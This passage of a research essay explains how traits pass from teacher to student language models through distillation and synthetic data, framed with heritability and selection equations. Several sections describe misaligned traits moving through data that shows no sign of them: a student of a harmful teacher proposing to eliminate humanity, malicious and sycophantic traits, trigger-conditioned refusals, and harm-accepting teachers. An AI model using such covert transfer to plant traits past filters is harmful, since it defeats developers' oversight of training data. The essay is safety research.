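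Another option is to keep all the old data and add each generation's outputs to it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* reports that this can keep a chain stable, and a possible reason can be seen in the linear model. The first student learns from 40 examples averaging 0.90 and ends up at 0.82. If the next student learns from those 40 examples and 40 more averaging 0.82, its expected trait is (5 + 36 + 32.8)/90, which is again 0.82. The new examples have the same average that a student would reach from the old ones alone, so the trait stays at 0.82 after the first shift.

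Models may also learn from each other. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on science questions and another on school mathematics. Over 15 generations, they updated each copy on a mixture of its original data and new text from both models. The table gives the loss before and after, where lower is better:

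| Share of new synthetic text | Science model on science | Mathematics model on mathematics | Science model on mathematics | Mathematics model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 |
| Half | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| All | 2.8 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

With a half-and-half mixture, each model improved on the other's subject and lost little on its own. With synthetic text alone, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics. The half-and-half mixture also raised the similarity of the models' answers to science questions from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical. Training without synthetic text lowered it to 0.70.

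The linear model produces the same convergence without any selection. Two base models with θ values of 0.9 and 0.3, both with m = 0.2, end up 0.60 apart if each trains only on its own outputs. If both train on an equal mixture of their outputs, they settle at 0.66 and 0.54, only 0.12 apart. The selection term stays at zero throughout because both teachers have the same cultural fitness.

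## Traits passed on through data that do not show them

Most of the traits discussed so far, such as refusals, regular verbs and mentions of goblins, are visible in the training text. But a student can also acquire a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 with a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it loved owls, or another animal or tree. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, also GPT-4.1, on the numbers without the prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite more than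 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. In another experiment, a teacher with harmful tendencies wrote the numbers, and the researchers removed any with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that one student trained on the rest still proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

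Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, extended the result to more complex traits. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its numbers and its token probabilities for them answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. Without the probabilities, a student needed 50 times as many examples and reached at most 17%. Another teacher, which was good at counting letters, wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and training on the text of these answers alone raised its students' counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

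### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. A student at the original weights takes one training step towards the teacher's new outputs. That step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

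Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If that change, Δ, was a small training step that strengthened a trait, the student's step will strengthen the trait too, unless the change has no effect on the teacher's outputs for those inputs.

This guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from different weights than its teacher. For example, a model's only output might be the sum of its two weights. Training moves the teacher from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so its output is 3. If a student also starts at (0, 0), training it to match that output raises both weights, as the teacher's training did. A student that starts at (4, 1) has an output of 5, so training it to match the teacher lowers both weights.

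The theorem covers only one training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on small networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher was trained to recognise digits with the ten outputs. The student was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it averaged 55% accuracy on digits, against 10% for guessing. About 78% of the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

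The inputs and outputs used for teaching also matter. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) find in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that transfer is weaker with fewer extra outputs, because fewer outputs reveal less of the change in the teacher's weights. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' outputs for digits. In one small network, students made the mistake 41% as often as their teacher. In a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, they almost never made it, so a shared starting point is not sufficient for transfer.

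### What the numbers carry

The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but a teacher prompted to favour owls has the same weights as its student. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal in this case to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would choose different next tokens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect.

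Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the signal in a whole response. For a response r to a request p, the preference gap is

G = log P(r | owl prompt, p) − log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

averaged over several neutral prompts. A sequence with a probability of 0.003 under the owl prompt and 0.002 under a neutral one has a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Some sequences have negative gaps. But the teacher more often writes the sequences that its prompt favours, so the average gap is positive whenever the prompt affects its replies at all.

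Training on sequences with positive gaps tends to move the student towards behaving as if it had the owl prompt. The effect of one example is hard to detect. Across 1,000 examples, the correlation between an example's gap and the student's movement after one step was between 0.05 and 0.27, depending on the model and trait. The researchers then sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85, partly because group averages are less noisy than single examples.

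Penalising movement in the trait's direction during training cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% in students of a malicious teacher, but a developer can use this method only against a trait they already suspect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise argue that students mostly learn a single direction. They added a fixed vector, derived from the teacher's prompt, to the internal activity of an ordinary Qwen model. For four of 16 animals, this never produced a preference for the animal, and subliminal learning failed for the same four. But a single vector doesn't explain everything. The best vector Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters reached 48.8% accuracy, while the best students reached 59.8%.

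### Where transfer failed

In the original study, preferences did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen student. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar failure of transfer with letter counting. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, though it reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly. Some other experiments have found weak transfer between different base models.

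In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026), Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría tested whether the effect holds in open models that share a base with their teachers. They repeated the animal experiment with numbers on Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general result. They then added Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B, preferences for actors and politicians, and chess moves as training data. They did not repeat the experiments with code, chains of reasoning or misaligned teachers.

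Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after control training and in 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. Preferences for actors and animals did not differ significantly in how strongly they passed on. Chess moves also passed on preferences, but generally less effectively than numbers. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none for any trait or type of data.

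In Qwen, the effect was reversed for some animals. Students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than control students did. The test may be partly responsible, because only about half of Qwen's answers were valid after training on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, compared with 99% in the controls. Feng, Springer and colleagues note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mention the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

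Ministral's result may also depend on how the researchers trained it. They used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a limited correction to them. A higher rank allows a more complex correction. Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of such adapters, since it peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that the peak disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each rank. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, and a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. The reproduction used 10,000 examples, rank 8 and one learning rate, so Ministral might acquire the preferences under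 other settings.

### What a filter can select

None of these studies uses the Price equation, but their results limit what it can show when applied to outputs. A filter produces a selection differential only for a property that varies among the outputs and correlates with the filter's score. Suppose the trait is whether an output mentions owls, with a value of 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Every number sequence has a trait value of 0, so the covariance between fitness and trait is 0, however strict the filter. If the student also writes number sequences, their trait values will be 0 too, and the equation will show no change, even though the student's responses to other prompts now express a love of owls.

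The earlier equation for filtering and learning took a teacher's trait to be the average of its candidate outputs, which doesn't work when those outputs don't show the trait. Suppose a teacher names owls in every answer about its favourite animal, a student trained on numbers the teacher generated does so in 60% of answers, and a control student does so in 12%. An analyst who scored the teacher by its numbers and the student by its answers would conclude that the student had gained 0.60 during learning, perhaps because its base model already tended to name owls. Scoring all three models on the same questions avoids this error. The student is then 0.40 below its teacher and 0.48 above the control, and the 0.48 is the effect of the teacher's preference.

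Whether a student shows a preference can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues found that a preference often disappeared when they tested a student with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

Selection among outputs can still affect the hidden trait, because the preference gap varies between outputs. If one sequence has a gap of 0.41 and another has a gap of −0.11, keeping only the first raises the average gap from 0.15 to 0.41, although neither sequence mentions owls. Dubiński and colleagues filtered the French-speaking teacher's numbers in a similar way, keeping the half most characteristic of the teacher compared with the original model. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested such selection by replacing some training examples during training. Replacements chosen for their large gaps produced stronger preferences than replacements chosen at random, in all six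 combinations of model and trait.

Selecting data can produce the effect without a biased teacher. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, started with 740,000 existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They kept the 25,000 pairs in which a prompt to be sycophantic most increased a model's preference for the preferred answer, and made a second selection using a prompt to be malicious. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the corresponding trait in all five students, four of which were not the model that scored the pairs.

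Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used uniformly random numbers. They estimated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then excluded some of those they estimated would pull it away from their chosen animal. This changed the model's reported favourite. The work is preliminary, but since no model wrote the numbers, the change must have come from the choice of which ones to train on.

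### Whether the signature is the trait

Arguably, the text did contain the trait, and counting owls was the wrong way to measure it. The best evidence for this comes from Hu and colleagues, who prove that, with unlimited data, no system prompt explains a teacher's outputs better than the prompt that produced them. They also built a method that searches for that prompt, and in 18 of 20 attempts on Qwen's number sequences, the prompt it recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on data that had barely changed the preferences of Llama students, so text can contain enough information to identify a trait that the student doesn't acquire.

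However, only the model that had written the numbers could extract that information. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from neutral ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the signal. In Long and Paulo's experiments, the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe, so no fixed set of numbers means "elephant".

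The signature, a gap in log-probability, is better understood as a relation between a text and a model than as the trait itself, which is the share of answers that name owls. The Price equation compares the same quantity in ancestors and descendants, so the gap cannot be substituted for that share. An analyst could treat the average gap as a separate trait by using one fixed model to score both the teacher's and the student's numbers, but a large gap would not establish that the student prefers owls. The gap is mainly useful for helping to explain the transmission term, since two teachers whose outputs both score zero for owls can have very different effects on their students.

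Sometimes the trait is visible in the text, but the filter misses it. In experiments on "phantom transfer", teachers with a preference for, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions. A judge model that had been told the target removed even subtle references to it, but students with different base models still acquired the preference. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference, which people and models could often identify by reading the data. A more sensitive score could detect such traces, and a filter could then select against them. When a trait passes between unrelated models, developers should therefore check the text again for visible traces. They may not find any, because the selected answer pairs also affected unrelated models and appeared to have nothing to do with the trait.

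## Teacher-student resemblance as a measure of heritability

In the owl example, the teacher's preference raised the student's rate of naming owls by 48 percentage points. If it raised the teacher's rate from 12%, the control student's rate, to 100%, then the student's rate rose about 55% as much as the teacher's. Breeders use a similar figure, heritability, to predict how much of selected parents' advantage will reappear in their offspring.

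### Heritability and the breeder's equation

*Visualizing genetic constraints* (2013) sets out the simplest biological model of a measurable trait. An individual's value is the sum of a part that comes from its parents' genes and a part that comes from its environment, such as the food available. If the two parts vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the trait:

V(trait) = V(genes) + V(environment)

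Heritability is the share of the total variation in a trait that is genetic. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) distinguishes broad-sense heritability, which counts all genetic variation, from narrow-sense heritability, h², which counts only variation from gene effects that add up. The narrow-sense measure is limited to these effects because a parent passes on single genes rather than whole combinations.

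Biologists can estimate h² without knowing any of the genes by plotting offspring's trait values against the average of their two parents' values. The slope of the best-fit line is h². If h² for height is 0.4, parents who are 10 cm taller than average will have offspring about 4 cm taller than average. According to *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, h² is typically up to 0.30 for behaviour and averages 0.46 for body form.

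The breeder's equation, which *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) traces to work by Lush in 1943, uses h² to make a forecast:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. R is the response, the average of the offspring minus the population average. If a flock of sheep averages 60 kg and a breeder mates animals averaging 70 kg, S is 10 kg. If the lambs grow up to average 64 kg, R is 4 kg, and the realized heritability, R/S, is 0.4. *forqs* (2013), which describes a program for simulating evolution, reports that the equation correctly predicted the response in simulated populations with heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

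The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation. Suppose the students of a teacher with trait z average a + bz, and that departures from this line have nothing to do with a teacher's influence. Then

change in mean z = [a − (1 − b)E(z)] + b Cov(c, z)

The bracket is the constitutive bias, the change that would occur if every teacher had equal influence. The breeder's equation leaves it out, which is reasonable for sheep in a stable environment, where the lambs of unselected parents weigh about as much as their parents. With models it can be large. In the first version of the example with teachers A and B, S was −0.10 and average caution fell by 0.05, so R/S is 0.5. But if both teachers had had equal influence, caution would have risen by 0.02. Relative to that level, it fell by 0.07, which gives a ratio of 0.7. This is also the slope of the line through the two teachers and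 their students.

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the breeder's equation to an image generator. In each of six rounds, a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion trained on the previous round's pictures. The trait was the amount of fine detail, and the setting that controls how closely pictures follow their prompts acted as selection. Detail built up when this setting was high, and the pictures blurred when it was low. The trends matched a model in which only the most detailed 5% of pictures reproduce at the high setting, and only the least detailed 30% at the low one.

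No one discarded any pictures, though, so the percentages describe the trend but don't measure heritability. Heritability in that model also depends on how strict the selection is, so it isn't a fixed property of the trait. The inherited variance in each round equals the variance among the selected pictures, so heritability settles at the share of variance that survives selection, which is about 0.14 when the top 5% of a bell curve is selected.

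### The teacher-student slope

For distillation, the counterpart of the parent-offspring slope is the teacher-student slope, the change in a student's trait per unit change in its teacher's:

b = Cov(teacher's trait, student's trait)/Var(teacher's trait)

With two teachers, b is the difference between their students divided by the difference between the teachers. In the linear learner, b equals 1 − m.

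Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that is genetic, and models have no genes, so the slope b is not a heritability. It can exceed 1 if students exaggerate the differences between their teachers, and it can be negative. It also doesn't measure the overall level of the trait. If every student were 0.20 more cautious than its teacher, b would be 1, the same as if every student matched its teacher.

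The slope b depends on the whole training setup, so it should be reported with the trait, the base model, the training method and the amount of data. In the linear learner with k = 10, b is 0.80 after 40 examples and 0.98 after 400. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports the same direction of change in real models, including pairs from different families. When a Qwen teacher's prompt gave it a false identity, a Gemma student trained on 100,000 of its outputs ranked that identity first, although the researchers had removed every mention of the name. Preferences for animals and plants also grew with more data across families, but less strongly and less regularly than within a family.

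### Separating the teacher from the base model

Parents and offspring resemble each other partly because they live in the same place. A teacher and student may likewise resemble each other because they share a base model or pretraining data. Suppose that one base model starts at 0.80 for caution and another at 0.40, that each has a teacher at its own level, and that students end up only 20% of the way from their base model's level to their teacher's:

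| | Teacher at 0.80 | Teacher at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's base model at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Student's base model at 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

If each teacher taught only students from its own base model, a researcher would see 0.80 and 0.40, calculate a slope of 1, and conclude that distillation copies caution perfectly. Comparing along either row gives the true slope, 0.2.

Biologists deal with this problem by cross-fostering, in which they move eggs or newborns to other parents' nests. Crossing teachers with base models does the same for distillation. Biologists usually want to remove the foster parents' effect to see what the birth parents passed on, but in distillation the teacher is the foster parent, and the slope should capture its effect.

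The closest existing experiment uses instruction datasets in place of teachers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when a question describes the same odds as survival or as mortality. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for models grouped by pretraining and 0.028 for models grouped by instruction data. Both scores are low, so pretraining mattered more but left most of the variation unexplained. The two models also differ in architecture, so the experiment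 can't separate its effect from that of pretraining.

Writing style seems to depend more on the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students with the same base model but different teachers reproduced their own teacher's characteristic phrasing more than that of other teachers. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), a classifier attributed the text of two students of GPT to GPT, although one had started from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model.

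Earlier distillation between models can confound comparisons of teachers and students. To reduce this risk, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) mostly pairs teachers and students from different American companies, which face legal restrictions on distilling each other's models.

### The Imprinting study

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used a design close to cross-fostering to study a trait that matters to safety. They made two teachers by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one towards accepting harm and the other towards avoiding it. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury, and the model either holds the change or treats the risk as low enough to proceed. They made a second pair of teachers from Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion weights).

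The trait was harm avoidance on ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. The harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher chose safety in 56.3% of cases, the harm-accepting one in 24.9%, and the original model in 50.6%. The altered teachers showed no statistically significant differences from the original in reasoning, instruction-following or refusal of harmful requests.

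The teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each. The students therefore saw the same questions with correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Three student models learned from each teacher:

| Teachers | Student | After harm-accepting teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher | Slope |
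|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.249 and 0.563) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.587 | 0.88 |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 0.281 | 0.515 | 0.75 |
| | Ministral-8B | 0.189 | 0.342 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (0.212 and 0.480) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.308 | 0.443 | 0.51 |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.01 |
| | Ministral-8B | 0.104 | 0.164 | 0.22 |

Shared ancestry can't produce the gap, because both teachers in a pair come from the same model and both students in a row come from the same base. The slopes also weren't consistently higher when teacher and student came from the same model family. Ministral and Mistral Small come from the same company, but Ministral's slope was lower with the Mistral teachers than with the Qwen ones. Tang and Yen did not establish why the Mistral teachers had less effect.

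The slopes, calculated from Tang and Yen's scores, make sense only if teachers and students were tested in the same way. Tang and Yen describe a single evaluation procedure. They say that the students reasoned step by step before choosing, but not whether the teachers did. A difference would matter, since the untrained Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in about 35% of cases when it reasoned first and 17% when it answered directly.

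The slopes of 0.88 and 0.75 also come from one random seed, the one that gave the widest gap for both students. Over three seeds, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B was 27.7, 18.7 and 23.2 percentage points, and for Granite it was 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7. The average slopes are 0.74 and 0.62, with standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.06. These averages are better estimates, though they still come from a single pair of teachers.

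A slope calculated from only two teachers can hide a nonlinear relationship. Students of the original Qwen3-32B scored 0.456 (Qwen2.5-7B), 0.447 (Granite) and 0.251 (Ministral). Between the harm-accepting teacher and the original, the slopes are 0.57, 0.65 and 0.24, in the same order. Between the original and the harm-avoiding teacher, they are 2.3, 1.2 and 1.6. These last three slopes are unreliable because the two teachers' scores differ by only 5.7 points, but the slope is steeper in this range for all three students. Perhaps fine-tuning made the harm-avoiding teacher's text more distinctive than its own score suggests.

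Ministral illustrates the difference between slope and level. It avoided harm in only 14% of cases before distillation, so even the harm-accepting teacher, at 25%, made it more careful. If θ in the linear learner is Ministral's starting level and the slope is 0.48, its two distilled versions should score about 19% and 34%, which matches their observed scores. For the other two students of the Qwen3 teachers, the same calculation predicts scores three to five points too low.

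Greater harm avoidance also had a drawback, because the harm-avoiding teachers' students were mostly less willing to accept property damage for the sake of the goal, even when no person was at risk. The teachers had no consistent effect on how students did on two tests of refusing harmful requests. The Qwen3 teachers hardly differed on those tests, so there was little difference to inherit and a slope would be meaningless.

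### What changes the slope

Tang and Yen next looked for the part of the text that carried the trait. About 2% of the text consisted of divergence tokens, where the two teachers would choose differently. Leaving these out of training reduced the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of other tokens had no such effect. Granite's reduced gap is well below the range of its three seeds, but Qwen2.5-7B's is not, so part of Qwen2.5-7B's reduction could be chance.

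After a third model paraphrased the answers, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was still more careful than the harm-accepting teacher's in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The rewriter also influenced the students, so it should count as another parent in the Price equation. When Ministral, the least careful of the student models, rewrote the answers, every Qwen2.5-7B student ended up at least 10 points less careful than before distillation, whichever teacher had written the originals.

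The training method also mattered. In on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, the gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, averaged over three seeds. With the same teachers and base models as before, the slopes were only 0.24 and 0.29.

Mixing two teachers' answers tests the assumption that students blend their sources. When half of the training answers came from the original Qwen3-32B and half from the harm-accepting version, Granite scored 0.382, close to 0.364, the midpoint of its scores when trained on each source alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.474, well above its midpoint of 0.383 and slightly above its score when trained on the original's answers alone. Each mixture had only one seed, so it isn't clear whether Qwen2.5-7B departs from blending.

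Tang and Yen also tried to remove the trait after distillation, using students of the harm-accepting and original teachers. Preference training on general safety examples made all the students more careful but did not eliminate the difference between the two groups, which shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers nearly eliminated the difference, but only by reducing every student's harm avoidance to below 8%. A slope near zero can therefore mean that all the students have little caution left.

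### Transfer ratios and thresholds

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used several levels of the trait instead of two. They weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to five different degrees. Each altered teacher answered harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same original model trained on the answers. The trait was the share of 100 harmful requests that a model complied with. The transfer ratio is

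τ = (student's rate − control student's rate)/(altered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where the control student learned from the unaltered teacher. τ is 0 if the alteration has no effect on the student and 1 if the student changes as much as the teacher did. The table leaves out the mildest alteration, which changed the teachers too little to give a meaningful ratio:

| Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | τ | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | τ |
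|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unaltered) | 2% | – | 4% (unaltered) | 6% | – |
| 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama-2's students barely changed until their teacher complied with almost everything, whereas Qwen2.5's changed steadily. König and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Llama-2 resistant to small influences. They trained only one student at each level of teacher alteration, and 19% of the most altered Llama-2 teacher's outputs were incoherent, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

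No single heritability can summarise either column. A ratio of 0.32 for Llama-2 would predict that a teacher at 45% raises its student's rate by 14 points, but the actual rise was 3. The students' average rate also depends on how much the teachers differ. Two Llama-2 teachers at 45% would have students at about 5%, while a pair at 1% and 94%, with nearly the same average, would have students averaging 13.5%. The breeder's equation gives nearly the same prediction for both pairs because it uses only the mean of the selected parents.

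The ratio also differs from the local slope because its baseline is always the unaltered teacher. Between the last two Qwen2.5 teachers, the teacher's rate rose by 9 points and the student's by 19, a local slope of 2.1. Part of this steepness comes from using percentages, since a teacher near 100% has little room to rise. On a log-odds scale, the local slopes for Qwen2.5 still increase, but much less sharply, from 0.34 at the mildest alteration to 0.57, 0.60 and 0.90.

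A slope from one generation may also fail to predict the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a trait through ten generations that learned from text with no visible sign of it. The original teachers showed the trait in every answer, their students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. If each generation had kept 55.6% of the previous rate, the tenth would have shown the trait in only 0.3% of answers. Each generation after the first actually kept about 90% of the previous rate on average. Llama-2's threshold would suggest the opposite pattern, because a student at 25% would be too mildly altered to pass on much. The result also depended on the test prompt, since a tenth-generation student showed no trace of the trait without the system prompt used in its training.

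### Broad traits and rare ones

A trait that appears only under rare conditions leaves little evidence in a sample of ordinary text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared such a trait with a broader one. Some teachers had trained on benchmark questions. Others refused nearly every request containing a certain trigger but otherwise behaved normally. Students learned from number sequences or answers to everyday questions, either by training on the sampled text or by matching the teacher's token probabilities.

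Students of the benchmark-trained teachers improved on GPQA, the science test, from an average of 26.3% to 31.1% after training on the everyday answers. Triggered refusals didn't pass to students through sampled text, and the refusal rate stayed at about 1%. But students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the same everyday questions refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average, and one refused 85.5%, so a teacher's probabilities can contain traces of a behaviour that almost never appears in its samples.

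Broad traits sometimes transfer only weakly. Gemma-4B's benchmark-trained teacher scored 35 points above the original model, and a student trained on its sampled answers gained 6.6 points, a ratio of 0.19. The evidence from number sequences is weaker still. Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.5 points on GPQA after training on a benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and 2.0 after training on an ordinary teacher's, a difference of about three questions. The corresponding difference on ARC-Challenge, a larger test of school science, was 8.9 points, which is more convincing. Most of the results come from a single seed.

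Another broad trait is the order in which a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) measured how far agents' habits diverged, on a scale where 0 means identical. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work, diverged from its teacher by 0.250. Different generations of the same model family diverged by 0.518. A single model's habits diverged by 0.533 between two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feedback.

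The teacher and student used the same scaffold, which could explain part of their similarity. The comparison also leaves out Qwen2.5-32B, the student's starting model, so it can't show how much closer to Claude the student moved during training. Estimating a slope would take more than one teacher-student pair, so other copies of Qwen2.5-32B would have to learn from other agents in the same scaffold.

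### An experiment to estimate the slope

A better experiment could use eight teachers, four base models for the students and three seeds for each pairing, or 96 students in all. The teachers would come from two model families, four from each, with their traits spread evenly across the range. Every student would train on the same questions and the same number of tokens. The researchers would fit

student's trait = aⱼ + bⱼ × teacher's trait + error

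with a separate level aⱼ and slope bⱼ for each base model j, and check whether the slopes also differ between the teacher families.

The extra teachers would improve the slope's precision only slightly. In Tang and Yen's experiment, a student's harm avoidance typically varied by about three points between seeds. With three seeds and their two Qwen3 teachers, the slope's standard error is about 0.08, and eight teachers over the same range would reduce it only to about 0.06. But with two teachers, it's impossible to detect a bend or a threshold in the relationship between teacher and student scores, or to tell whether one teacher was unusual. More seeds wouldn't help identify an unusual teacher, because all its students learn from the same text.

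For each base model, some students should also learn from an unaltered teacher, and others from a teacher fine-tuned in the same format on irrelevant content. These controls are needed because irrelevant training can also change a teacher's behavior. In Tang and Yen's pilot, which trained teachers to agree or disagree with statements, statements unrelated to safety or personality produced 68% of the increase in harm acceptance when the teachers answered directly.

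Error in measuring the teachers makes the slope look too small. Suppose the teachers' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each score comes from 100 prompts, which adds an error of about 0.05. The observed variance is then 0.0125 instead of 0.0100, and a true slope of 0.75 appears as 0.60. Error in the students' scores adds noise but doesn't shift the slope in this way. The correction is to test each teacher on two separate sets of prompts, giving scores T₁ and T₂, and the students on a third set, giving S:

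b = Cov(T₁, S)/Cov(T₁, T₂)

The errors in T₁ and T₂ are independent, so the denominator estimates only the variance of the teachers' true rates. All three sets should come from the same pool of prompts and use the same instructions, including whether the model reasons before answering.

The experiment would need only modest compute with students of this size. Each of Tang and Yen's students took less than two hours to fine-tune on one GPU, so fine-tuning 96 would take under 200 GPU-hours, plus the time to train the teachers, generate their answers and run the tests.

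## Constitution-guided data as a designed bias against selection

Tang and Yen tried to make students more careful after distillation. Developers can also add data that pulls every student towards the same level of a trait, θ, whichever teacher it learned from. In the linear learner, θ was the level the base model favoured. Developers can at least partly choose θ by writing data to fit a constitution.

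Such a pull could protect a trait that selection is reducing. Suppose customers dislike refusals, so developers keep picking less cautious teachers. If every new student also trains on data that favours caution, the transmission term may offset that loss of caution. Selection and transmission also opposed each other in Nettle's simulation of virtuoso singers, but nobody had designed the bias in how those singers learned.

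Anthropic treats one such document, *Claude's Constitution*, as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but warns that Claude's actual behaviour may depart from it.

### Constitutional AI

The method dates from 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harmful outputs. Their first stage had five steps:

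1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to draw out harm, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
2. The same model criticises its answer under a principle picked at random from a list of 16.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
4. It repeats the criticism and the rewriting until there are four revisions.
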